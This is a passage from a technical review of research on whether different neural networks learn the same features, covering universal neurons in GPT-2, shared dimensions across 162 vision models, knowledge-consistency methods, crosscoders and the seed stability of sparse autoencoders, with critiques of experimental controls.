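In the reference model, GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons counted as universal, or about 1.3 percent. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Pythia-160M does not fit that idea well, since it is close to GPT-2 small in size but has a much lower share.

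A neuron counts as "universal" here if its average correlation over four models is high, even if it doesn't match well in every one. A neuron with correlations of 0.95 in three models and 0.35 in the fourth would average 0.80 and could still qualify. Such cases seem to be uncommon. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four correlations averaged only 0.105.

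The neurons that passed tend to have larger weights than the rest, even though training penalised large weights, which suggests that these neurons are useful to the network. They are also inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that each respond to one specific property. The input to a typical non-universal neuron instead follows a bell curve.

Many universal neurons also have an obvious meaning. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond most strongly to the letter itself and somewhat less to tokens that begin with it. One neuron is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. Others respond to a token's position, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to places in a particular region, such as Canada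 or Japan.

The 1 to 5 percent figure is a share of neurons, and the share of features that recur could be much higher. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated properties, and comparing neurons one at a time misses any feature that two networks spread across their neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues take the low figure as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour. They suggest repeating the experiment with features from sparse autoencoders, which separate these mixed properties.

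The same paper also compared the models more loosely and found much more agreement. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as years, and others lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until neurons that lower them outnumber them near the end. The layers therefore have similar roles in all five models, although very few individual neurons match one to one.

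### Training, thresholds and the removal of universal neurons

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when universal neurons appear during training. They measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens in five GPT-2 small models at 25, 50 and 75 percent of training. They compared a reference model with each of the others separately instead of averaging over four models. A neuron needed a good counterpart in only one other model to count in that comparison, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

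| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | Universal at 0.5 | Universal at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons rises with training at every threshold, mostly before the halfway point. The choice of threshold has a far larger effect. At the last checkpoint, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by 4.7, whereas 200,000 further steps of training multiply the share at a threshold of 0.5 by only 1.2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold. A statement such as "5 percent of neurons are universal" therefore means little unless the threshold is given.

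Universal neurons also tend to stay universal during training. More than 80 percent of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, rising to more than 90 percent in the last two of the twelve layers. Neurons in the middle layers stopped being universal more often.

Nandan and colleagues then tested whether these neurons matter to the network's predictions by ablating them, which means setting their outputs to zero while the network was running. They measured the increase in the network's prediction error and the change in its next-token probabilities. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The effect of removing universal neurons was by far the largest in the first layer.

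The control group was much larger than the group of universal neurons. The paper describes it as all the non-universal neurons, which at a threshold of 0.5 would be about 94 percent of the total. In GPT-2 small, that is nearly 35,000 neurons, compared with roughly 2,100 universal ones. The comparisons within single layers also used all the neurons of each kind.

This imbalance should make universal neurons look less important, since removing more neurons should do more damage, and Nandan and colleagues count the small number of universal neurons as evidence of their importance. But the result is hard to accept without further evidence, because it would mean that GPT-2 small predicts text almost normally with the great majority of its feed-forward neurons switched off. A control experiment should remove 2,100 non-universal neurons with weights of similar size from the same layers. Universal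 neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so part of the effect of removing them may come from the size of their weights rather than from their being shared.

Even a large effect on the output would show only that the network uses these neurons, not that they make its predictions more accurate on unfamiliar text.

### Comparing 162 vision models by how they group images

Mahner and colleagues studied representations at a level between the whole layer and the single neuron. They analysed 162 vision models that differ in architecture, training data and training task, so anything the models share persists across much larger changes than a new seed. Each model processed 22,248 photographs of objects from the THINGS image collection, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the activations of the model's penultimate layer, the last one before the output.

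They then converted these activations into a table of similarities. The similarity of images i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two images' activations and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical activations give a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0. Every model yields a table of the same size, whatever the number of neurons in its layer, and rotating the layer does not affect the table.

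A table with 22,248 rows and columns is too large to interpret directly, so Mahner and colleagues reduced each table to 50 dimensions. They looked for a smaller table W, with one row per image and 50 columns, that made WWᵀ as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension. Its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each image belongs to that dimension and cannot be negative.

Four photographs, of a dog, a cat, an apple and a pear, are enough to show how this works. Suppose that a model gives the two animals a similarity of 1, the two fruits a similarity of 1, and every animal–fruit pair a similarity of 0. Two dimensions then reproduce the table exactly:

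| Image | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0 | 1 |
| Pear | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying two images' entries in each column and adding the products gives their similarity. The dog and the cat score 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the dog and the apple score 0. The procedure's dimensions correspond to animals and fruit, even though it was not given those categories.

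The ban on negative entries makes the dimensions comparable between models. Without it, rotating the columns of W would leave the similarities unchanged, so separate dimensions for "animals" and "fruit" would fit no better than countless mixtures of the two. According to Mahner and colleagues, excluding negative entries leaves only the order of the dimensions arbitrary.

### Pairing the dimensions and scoring them

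Mahner and colleagues compared two models by pairing each of the 50 dimensions in one with a different dimension in the other. They measured each pair's agreement by the squared cosine similarity between the two columns of loadings, and used an algorithm to find the set of pairs with the highest total. Some dimensions may not be paired with their best match, because several can have the same one.

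Suppose that one model has dimensions P and Q, the other has R and S, and their agreement is as follows:

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 |

R is the best match for both P and Q, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, but they can't share it. Pairing P with R leaves Q with S, for a total of 1.0. Pairing P with S and Q with R gives 1.4, so the algorithm chooses that pairing, and P scores 0.6 even though it matches R better.

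A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two columns without negative entries overlap somewhat even if they are unrelated. Mahner and colleagues shuffled the images in one of the two columns, measured how much agreement remained, and rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect recovery in every model. "Universal" and "model-specific" refer here to the upper and lower ends of this scale.

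The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Part of the gap between the highest score and 1 comes from the method, because independent runs on the same model also yield somewhat different dimensions. The agreement between these runs sets a ceiling on the scores, with a median of 0.84. The best dimension reached 64 percent of that ceiling, so no dimension recurs fully in all the models, even after allowing for measurement error.

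Most of the models contain both universal and model-specific dimensions. In 80 percent of them, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter for universality and at least one in the bottom quarter. The ranking of the models by universality was similar for a different set of photographs, which show objects in cluttered scenes from unusual angles (correlation 0.81), and for rankings based on only 32 of the models (correlation 0.97).

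Training is responsible for most of the agreement between the models. The shared dimensions could have come from the photographs themselves, since pictures of the sky, for example, have similar raw colours. To test this, Mahner and colleagues applied the same analysis to raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks, and all of these scored near the bottom of the scale.

### What the shared dimensions contain

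Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to judge 1,059 representative dimensions. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 images with the highest loadings and decided whether the images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither.

The raters found 78 percent of the dimensions with low universality uninterpretable, meaning that they chose "neither". Among those with high universality, the figure was 4 percent, and 80 percent showed a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. Purely visual dimensions, such as those for a colour or texture, were about equally common at all levels of universality. Raters agreed with the majority only moderately well (median agreement 0.67), but such noise could hardly produce a difference between 78 and 4 percent.

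A calculation without human raters gave a similar result. Each category has 12 photographs, so the researchers could measure how much of a dimension's variation lies between categories, such as dogs and chairs, and how much lies within them, such as between one dog and another. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78 percent of the variation lay between categories. In the least universal tenth, about 71 percent lay within categories. Mehrer and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks that differed only in their starting weights, which agreed on the categories but not on individual images.

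Low-scoring dimensions may still be meaningful. "Uninterpretable" means that people saw no common theme in the 64 images, but a network might use a regularity that people do not notice. Dimensions can also score low because models divide the same content differently. If one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for mammals, birds and insects, one-to-one pairing leaves at least two of the three without a good match.

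### Which models have more universal dimensions

Mahner and colleagues next averaged the 50 scores within each model and looked for properties that might explain why some models' features are more widely shared than others'. Neither accuracy nor size explained the differences. The average score's correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.04 across 101 models, and its correlation with the number of weights was 0.08 across all 162.

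The other comparisons changed one factor at a time:

| What differed | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained on ImageNet classification | No significant difference |
| Amount of training data | 6 trained on standard ImageNet and 6 on a larger version | No significant difference |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 of the same architecture | Higher for contrastive methods, but not significant after correction |
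| Use of captions in training | 9 of the same family | Lower for models trained only to match images with captions, but not significant |
| Visual task | 23 of the same architecture, trained on the same images | Significant: highest for recognising objects and scenes |

Contrastive methods train a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image. Their advantage over other methods was large but not statistically significant. Because the comparison included only ten models, this is weak evidence that the learning method makes no difference. The comparison that tested the effect of captions included only nine models, so its lack of significance is also weak evidence that captions make no difference.

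The visual task clearly mattered. Models trained to recognise objects or scenes scored higher than models trained to estimate depth or remove noise from images, though the averages for all these groups of tasks were low, between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for the full set. Training data can also matter if they are narrow enough. In a separate set of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half as much as those trained on varied objects. Both the task and the data can therefore affect universality, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion that no single factor accounts for it.

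### Agreement with monkeys and people

Universality was more closely related to how well a model's dimensions predict biological data. Mahner and colleagues used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Models with higher universality predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74. When the researchers split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, the more universal half predicted the recordings better.

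The human data came from an experiment in which people saw three images and chose the odd one out. Again, models with higher universality predicted the choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 percent of the choices and the less universal half predicted 37 percent, a modest but statistically reliable difference. Guessing would predict 33 percent.

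Both relationships remained after the researchers accounted for how closely each model's dimensions follow object categories. They also found that additional training to match human judgements of similarity raised universality in eight of the nine models they examined.

Brains and networks may arrive at similar features because they process the same visual world. The similarity may also arise because people chose both the models' tasks and the photographs. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models perform tasks people find useful and that the photographs show everyday objects. Models that learn to sort images into human categories would probably resemble one another and human observers, even if the visual world also allowed quite different ways of sorting those images.

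### The weight of the model-specific part

Mahner and colleagues tested whether universal dimensions, which recur across models, make sense to people and predict brain activity, also make up most of a model's representation. They removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's table of similarities. If the universal dimensions carried most of the structure, removing one should have worsened the match more than removing a model-specific dimension.

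How universal a dimension was had almost no relation to how much removing it damaged the model's similarity structure. The correlation was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median within individual models was 0.08. Model-specific dimensions therefore contribute about as much to this structure as universal ones do, and are a substantial part of how each model arranges images.

This result is compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, in which removing the non-universal neurons had little effect, because the two experiments measured different things. Nandan and colleagues switched off neurons in a working language model and observed its predictions. Mahner and colleagues removed columns from a table that describes a vision model and left the model intact. A dimension can strongly affect which images have similar representations in a model's penultimate layer but have little influence on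 the label the model assigns.

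## Separating shared features from model-specific ones

A neuron often responds to several properties of the input, and another network may have learned only some of them. A single matching score cannot separate the shared properties from the rest. Researchers have therefore tried to split the representation itself into a shared part and a model-specific part, either by predicting one network's activations from another's or by fitting one dictionary of features to both networks. The split depends heavily on the method, and the same method can find different features in two runs on the same network.

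### Predicting one network from another

Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, defined the shared part by prediction. They took two networks, A and B, trained for the same task, and recorded one layer's activations in each for the same images. A small additional network, g, then learned to predict B's activations from A's. This splits B's activations into two parts:

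xᴮ = g(xᴬ) + Δ.

The prediction g(xᴬ) contains the "consistent" features, and the remainder Δ contains the "inconsistent" ones. Liang and colleagues expected the consistent features to be reliable and the inconsistent ones to be mainly unreliable knowledge or noise. Chen and colleagues later made a similar claim about decision patterns.

The method also grades consistency by how complicated the prediction has to be. The network g has several routes from input to output, which pass through zero, one, two or more nonlinear layers. For example, a neuron in A might compute s while one in B computes the absolute value |s|. No multiple of s gives |s|, but one nonlinear layer is enough, because |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). B's neuron is therefore consistent with A at level one of "fuzziness", where level zero is a purely linear prediction. The direction of prediction also matters, because s cannot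 be recovered from |s| without knowing its sign.

During training, g minimises

‖g(xᴬ) − xᴮ‖² + λ Σₖ (p⁽ᵏ⁾)²,

where p⁽ᵏ⁾ controls how much signal comes through the kth nonlinear layer. The second term makes nonlinear routes costly, so g uses them only for what a linear route cannot predict. In the last convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-16, the linear component had a variance of 0.88. The components that needed one and two nonlinear layers had variances of 0.03 and 0.004.

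Liang and colleagues trained their networks on photographs from CUB200-2011 (200 bird species), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and Pascal VOC 2012 (20 kinds of object). For pairs of bird classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, g failed to predict 9 to 12 percent of the variance in each of two layers of AlexNet, and 12 to 20 percent in each of two layers of VGG-16. In the last convolutional layer of the much deeper ResNet-34, it failed to predict 78 percent.

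One of the paper's results does not fit its suggestion that deep networks differ because they overfit when they have few training photographs. When the two copies of ResNet-34 learned from separate halves of the bird photographs, the unpredicted share was only 28 percent. These copies should have overfitted more, since each had half as many examples, and they had no training photographs in common, yet g predicted one from the other far better.

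### What the change in accuracy shows

Liang and colleagues tested whether the inconsistent features are unreliable by removing them. They trained two bird classifiers, A and B, from different starting weights, replaced one layer's activations in B with the prediction g(xᴬ), and retrained the layers above that one while keeping g fixed. They gave the original networks the same additional training for a fair comparison.

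| Network | Better of the two originals | Linear consistent features | Consistent features with up to two nonlinear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 43.15% | 45.15% | 45.06% |
| VGG-16, later layer | 43.15% | 44.48% | 44.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.00% | 38.16% | 38.23% |
| ResNet-34 | 31.05% | 31.49% | 31.96% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.15% | 30.40% | 31.84% |

Accuracy usually rose by half a point to three points, though ResNet-50 did slightly worse than the better original when it used only the linear features. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. The experiment still shows that the inconsistent part of a layer could be removed from these networks without reducing their accuracy on new photographs of the same kind.

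This result does not establish that the inconsistent part was overfitted, because the classifier also benefited from the training of both networks. The new activations came from A, through layers trained to imitate B. Allen-Zhu and Li found that combining separately trained networks can raise accuracy by several points even if neither network's features are faulty. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the remainder Δ alone and compare its accuracy on the training photographs and on new ones. Overfitted features should give high accuracy only on the training photographs.

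The earlier example of car photographs shows that valid features can end up in the remainder. Suppose half the photographs show cars in the same mix as before, and the other half show neither headlights nor wheels. Then 40 percent of the photographs show both parts, 5 percent show only headlights and 5 percent show only wheels. Network A has a headlight detector and network B has a wheel detector, and each outputs 1 when its part is visible and 0 otherwise. The best prediction of B's output from A's is 0.89 when headlights are visible and 0.09 when they are not.

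That prediction accounts for 64 percent of the wheel detector's variance, so most of the variance counts as consistent even though A has no wheel detector. For a car with only its wheels visible, the prediction is 0.09, and the remaining 0.91 falls into the inconsistent part. Removing that part would remove the signal that lets B recognise the car.

Two further experiments in the paper compare a weak network with a strong one, and they provide even less evidence about reliability. AlexNet classified 56.97 percent of the bird photographs correctly, and ResNet-34 classified 73.09 percent. Liang and colleagues predicted ResNet-34's features from AlexNet's, called the remainder AlexNet's "blind spots", and added it back to the prediction. Adding the remainder back restores ResNet-34's features exactly, so the resulting 16.1-point gain over AlexNet is just the difference in accuracy between the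 two networks.

In the reverse experiment, removing AlexNet's "unreliable" features raised accuracy from 60.3 to 65.6 percent. The classifier's input was again computed from ResNet-34's activations, so the improvement may have come from the stronger network.

The largest gains came when the researchers moved networks to a narrower task. Two copies of ResNet-18 that had learned all 20 object categories in Pascal VOC then had to distinguish six kinds of animal. Consistent features raised accuracy from 37.65 to 53.52 percent. The prediction could leave out features that mattered only for the other 14 categories, so these gains reflect the features' relevance to the task more than agreement between the networks. None of the experiments tested the consistent features on photographs from a different source.

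### One dictionary for two networks

A sparse autoencoder lists individual features, whereas the prediction method only divides a layer's activations. The autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder calculates each feature's activation on a given input, which is zero for nearly all features. Its decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original vector. To keep the number of active features low, researchers either penalize the size of the activations (an L1 penalty) or keep only the k largest (TopK).

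A crosscoder extends this to several networks. For two networks, each feature i has one activation fᵢ on a given input but two decoder directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. The standard version minimises the average over many inputs of

‖xᴬ − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two networks, and the third is the sparsity penalty. A feature that helps to reconstruct only A should end up with a long direction for A and a very short one for B. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measure this with the relative decoder norm,

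Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B, and a value of 0.5 means both networks use it equally.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied a crosscoder to two small language models they had trained separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel subnetworks. Both had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. The crosscoder compared the outputs of the two models' third layers.

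Chaudhari and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. They called a feature shared if its value was between 0.3 and 0.7:

| Label | Range | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model | 0–0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 |
| Exclusive to the dense model | 0.7–1 | 3,226 |

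By this count, 82 percent of the features are shared, but whether a feature counts as shared depends on the formula. If a feature's direction has length 1 in the dense model and 0.5 in the other, the formula used for this count gives 0.75, which makes the feature exclusive to the dense model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula gives 0.67, which would make it shared under the same limits. The lengths also showed no clear division into three groups, so many features must lie near a boundary.

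The count also depends on a choice made before training. Chaudhari and colleagues first used a standard crosscoder and found many supposedly shared features whose directions in the two models were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity near zero). They concluded that the standard objective overestimates sharing when the models differ a lot, so they switched to a version that reserves part of the dictionary for shared features and forces each of these to have the same direction in both models. The 18,940 includes these reserved features, whose directions match because the method requires it. Other features labelled shared did not point the same way, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions.

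Opposite directions do not prove that the two features differ, because separately trained networks have no common coordinate system. If a layer passes its output directly to later weights, reversing the sign of both the output and those weights leaves the network's function unchanged but turns every cosine of 1 into −1. Unrelated coordinate systems would also give cosines near zero, even for features that both networks have. Comparing directions therefore cannot show whether the 18,940 features are shared.

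### How crosscoders produce wrong labels

The crosscoder's objective favors shared features. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature, and the candidates are two equally common and equally strong concepts. Both networks represent one concept, and only network A represents the other. Adding the shared concept reduces both networks' reconstruction errors, while adding the exclusive one reduces only A's. The exclusive concept would have to occur twice as often to reduce the total error as much.

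One dictionary entry can also combine two different concepts. If A has a feature for commas and B has one for the ends of clauses, the two will often be active on the same tokens. A single entry with a comma direction for A and a clause direction for B would reduce the reconstruction error for both networks. Its relative norm would be near 0.5, so two exclusive features would be mistaken for one shared feature. Checking the entry's activation would not expose the mistake, because the crosscoder computes one value from both networks together.

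Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the effect on artificial data, generating activations for two imaginary models from 2,048 known concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Their remedy, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some dictionary entries for each model and does not use them to reconstruct the other's activations. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all 2,048, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts mislabeled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

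The researchers then compared two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features that a standard crosscoder assigned most strongly to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so none was completely exclusive. The dedicated version makes some features completely exclusive by design, but the researchers choose in advance how many (5 percent in one comparison). It can therefore be used to look for candidate differences between two networks, but not to measure how much they share.

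The L1 penalty can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to A's activations and one of length 0.5 to B's. Its correct relative norm is 0.67. For each network, training minimises (length − c)² + λc over the contribution c, so c equals the length minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the contribution is 0.5 for A and zero for B. The relative norm becomes 1, so the concept appears exclusive to A although B represents it too.

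The L1 penalty also does not discourage duplicates. If a concept has strength 1 in both networks, one shared feature adds λ(1 + 1) to the loss, and two exclusive features that are active on the same inputs add λ + λ, which is the same amount. A TopK limit discourages duplicates because they take up two of the k places instead of one. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a TopK-style crosscoder for this reason, citing an earlier finding that artefacts of the L1 penalty can make shared features look model-specific.

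### One network, two sets of features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with additional decoders, and sparse autoencoders vary from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same layer of the same language model, using the same text in the same order. Only the seed that set each autoencoder's starting weights differed.

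Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

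Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across training runs. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on the smaller language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately when the feature would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder was active on characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some features with good descriptions did not recur.

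The language model was the same every time, so all of these mismatches came from the autoencoders. If a researcher trained one autoencoder on each of two different networks and found that 30 percent of the features matched, that rate would be no lower than the rate for two autoencoders trained on the same network, so it would not be evidence that the networks had learned different things.

### How the size of the dictionary matters

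Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. More recently, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) extended this result to much larger dictionaries and gave a reason to doubt its simplest interpretation. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

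| Features in each transcoder | Features shared by both seeds | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

The number of shared features more than doubles, but their share of the total falls by a factor of about 15 because larger dictionaries also add many more features that do not recur.

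At every transcoder size except the largest, most of the shared features closely matched a single neuron of the language model. Many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions. In transcoders with 262,000 features, the median cosine similarity between a non-neuron feature's initial and final encoder directions was 0.48. Features that stay near a random starting point will differ between seeds, whatever the language model has learned.

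Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more favourable account of large dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, a representation consists of a fixed set of elementary features, and a larger autoencoder recovers more of them, beginning with the most common. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions.

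These results are compatible with those for transcoders. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is 2 percent of a dictionary with 131,072. The same small set of features can appear reliably at every size while making up a shrinking share of the total. But Peng and colleagues varied the size and the training text and did not measure how much two seeds agree, so their evidence on seed agreement is indirect.

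Very small dictionaries can be highly consistent across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder with 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning. When the training was repeated with five seeds, an average of 93.3 percent of the features matched. With so few features, each has to describe a broad category of sentence, and there are fewer equally good ways to choose them.

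### Features that recur in 96 autoencoders

Comparing two runs can only classify a feature as matched or unmatched. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how likely each feature is to recur. The autoencoders differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once, and learned from the same billion tokens in the same order.

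For each feature in one autoencoder, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They divided this count by 95 to get the feature's reappearance probability, which averaged about 0.75. They called a feature stable if its probability was at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the others) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). Two tables in the paper give slightly different proportions for this set-up, with 45 or 52 percent of the features stable and 8 or 10 percent unstable.

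The average of 0.75 is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30 or 42 percent, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries.

Automatically generated descriptions suggest that unstable features tended to respond to substrings more often than stable ones did, and to phrases less often. The word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9 percent of the unstable features and 11.3 percent of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared for 4.1 percent of the unstable features and 32.0 percent of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one on phrases that refer back to something mentioned earlier.

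To find out whether stable or unstable features matter more, Gerasimov and colleagues masked features by setting their activations to zero. Stable features are active on 0.44 percent of tokens, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable ones, so to make the comparison fairer, the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. They chose the features at random and repeated each test ten times. They measured how much worse the autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's activations. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its error in predicting the next token.

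Masking unstable features made only a small difference to either measure, while masking a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. This comparison is better controlled than Nandan and colleagues' experiment with universal neurons because it accounts for how often features activate. However, it does not fully match how strongly they activate. Stable features are more often very strongly active, so removing them would do more harm even if recurrence itself made no difference. Stable features also recur across autoencoders for a single network, so the result does not show that features shared by separate networks matter more.

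Other evidence in the paper indicates that unstable features have some use. The researchers pooled the features of several autoencoders, built a dictionary from those most likely to recur and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. But during training, some of its features shifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

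The proportion of unstable features also depends on how the autoencoder is built and trained. About 8 percent of the features remained unstable even after training on ten billion tokens. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost none, at 0.3 to 0.6 percent, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. When it increased from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 percent in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent in one layer of Pythia-160M.

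### The same information in other coordinates

Gerasimov and colleagues next asked whether the unstable features have anything in common as a group. They could, as the earlier example of two small networks that both computed x₁ + x₂ shows. No neuron in one network had an exact counterpart in the other, but their hidden layers represented the same space along different axes.

GPT-2's unstable features behave somewhat like this. Their directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features. Measured by effective rank, groups of unstable features spread over about 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, while equally large groups of stable features spread over about 80 percent. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one autoencoder also accounted for the unstable features in another almost as well as the second autoencoder's own main dimensions did.

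Some overlap would occur by chance, since these subspaces take up more than half of the available dimensions. In a separate test that avoids part of this problem, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell one autoencoder's unstable features from its other features, using only their decoder directions. The classifier worked about equally well on other autoencoders, although few of the individual unstable features recur in them. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region of the representation across autoencoders.

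An experiment with artificial data shows that confining features to a shared region is enough to make them unstable across seeds. The researchers created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the autoencoders still agreed on the plane itself better than chance would predict.

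An unmatched feature may thus be the same information in other coordinates rather than an overfitted pattern. In the two small networks, a strict one-to-one rule would classify every hidden neuron as model-specific. Liang and colleagues' method would classify them all as consistent at the linear level, because weighted sums of one network's neurons predict the other's. But this method can also count two different features as consistent just because they often occur together, as with the headlight and wheel detectors.

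Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explanation accounts for all unstable features in real language models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that some are left over from a random start. A mismatch between two networks' features could come from different coordinates, from the extraction method or from a real difference in what the networks learned, and the match score alone is not enough to determine which.

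### Controls for a comparison

Extracting features from one network repeatedly sets a ceiling on the agreement the method could find between two networks. A researcher who compares networks A and B should also train two autoencoders on A with different seeds and match their features by the same rule. If 80 percent of features match between the two runs on A and 40 percent match between A and B, the networks probably differ. If only 42 percent match between the two runs on A, the 40 percent match with B is almost no evidence either way. Mahner and colleagues used this kind of ceiling for their vision models. Comparisons of decision patterns need one too, because repeated runs of an earlier method for extracting them overlapped by 21 percent.

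For a crosscoder, the equivalent control is to pair a network with a copy of itself whose activations have been randomly rotated. The two contain the same information, so any feature the crosscoder labels exclusive is an error. To test whether the crosscoder misses exclusive features, researchers can add artificial concepts to one network's activations and check whether it labels them exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a similar test on wholly artificial data.

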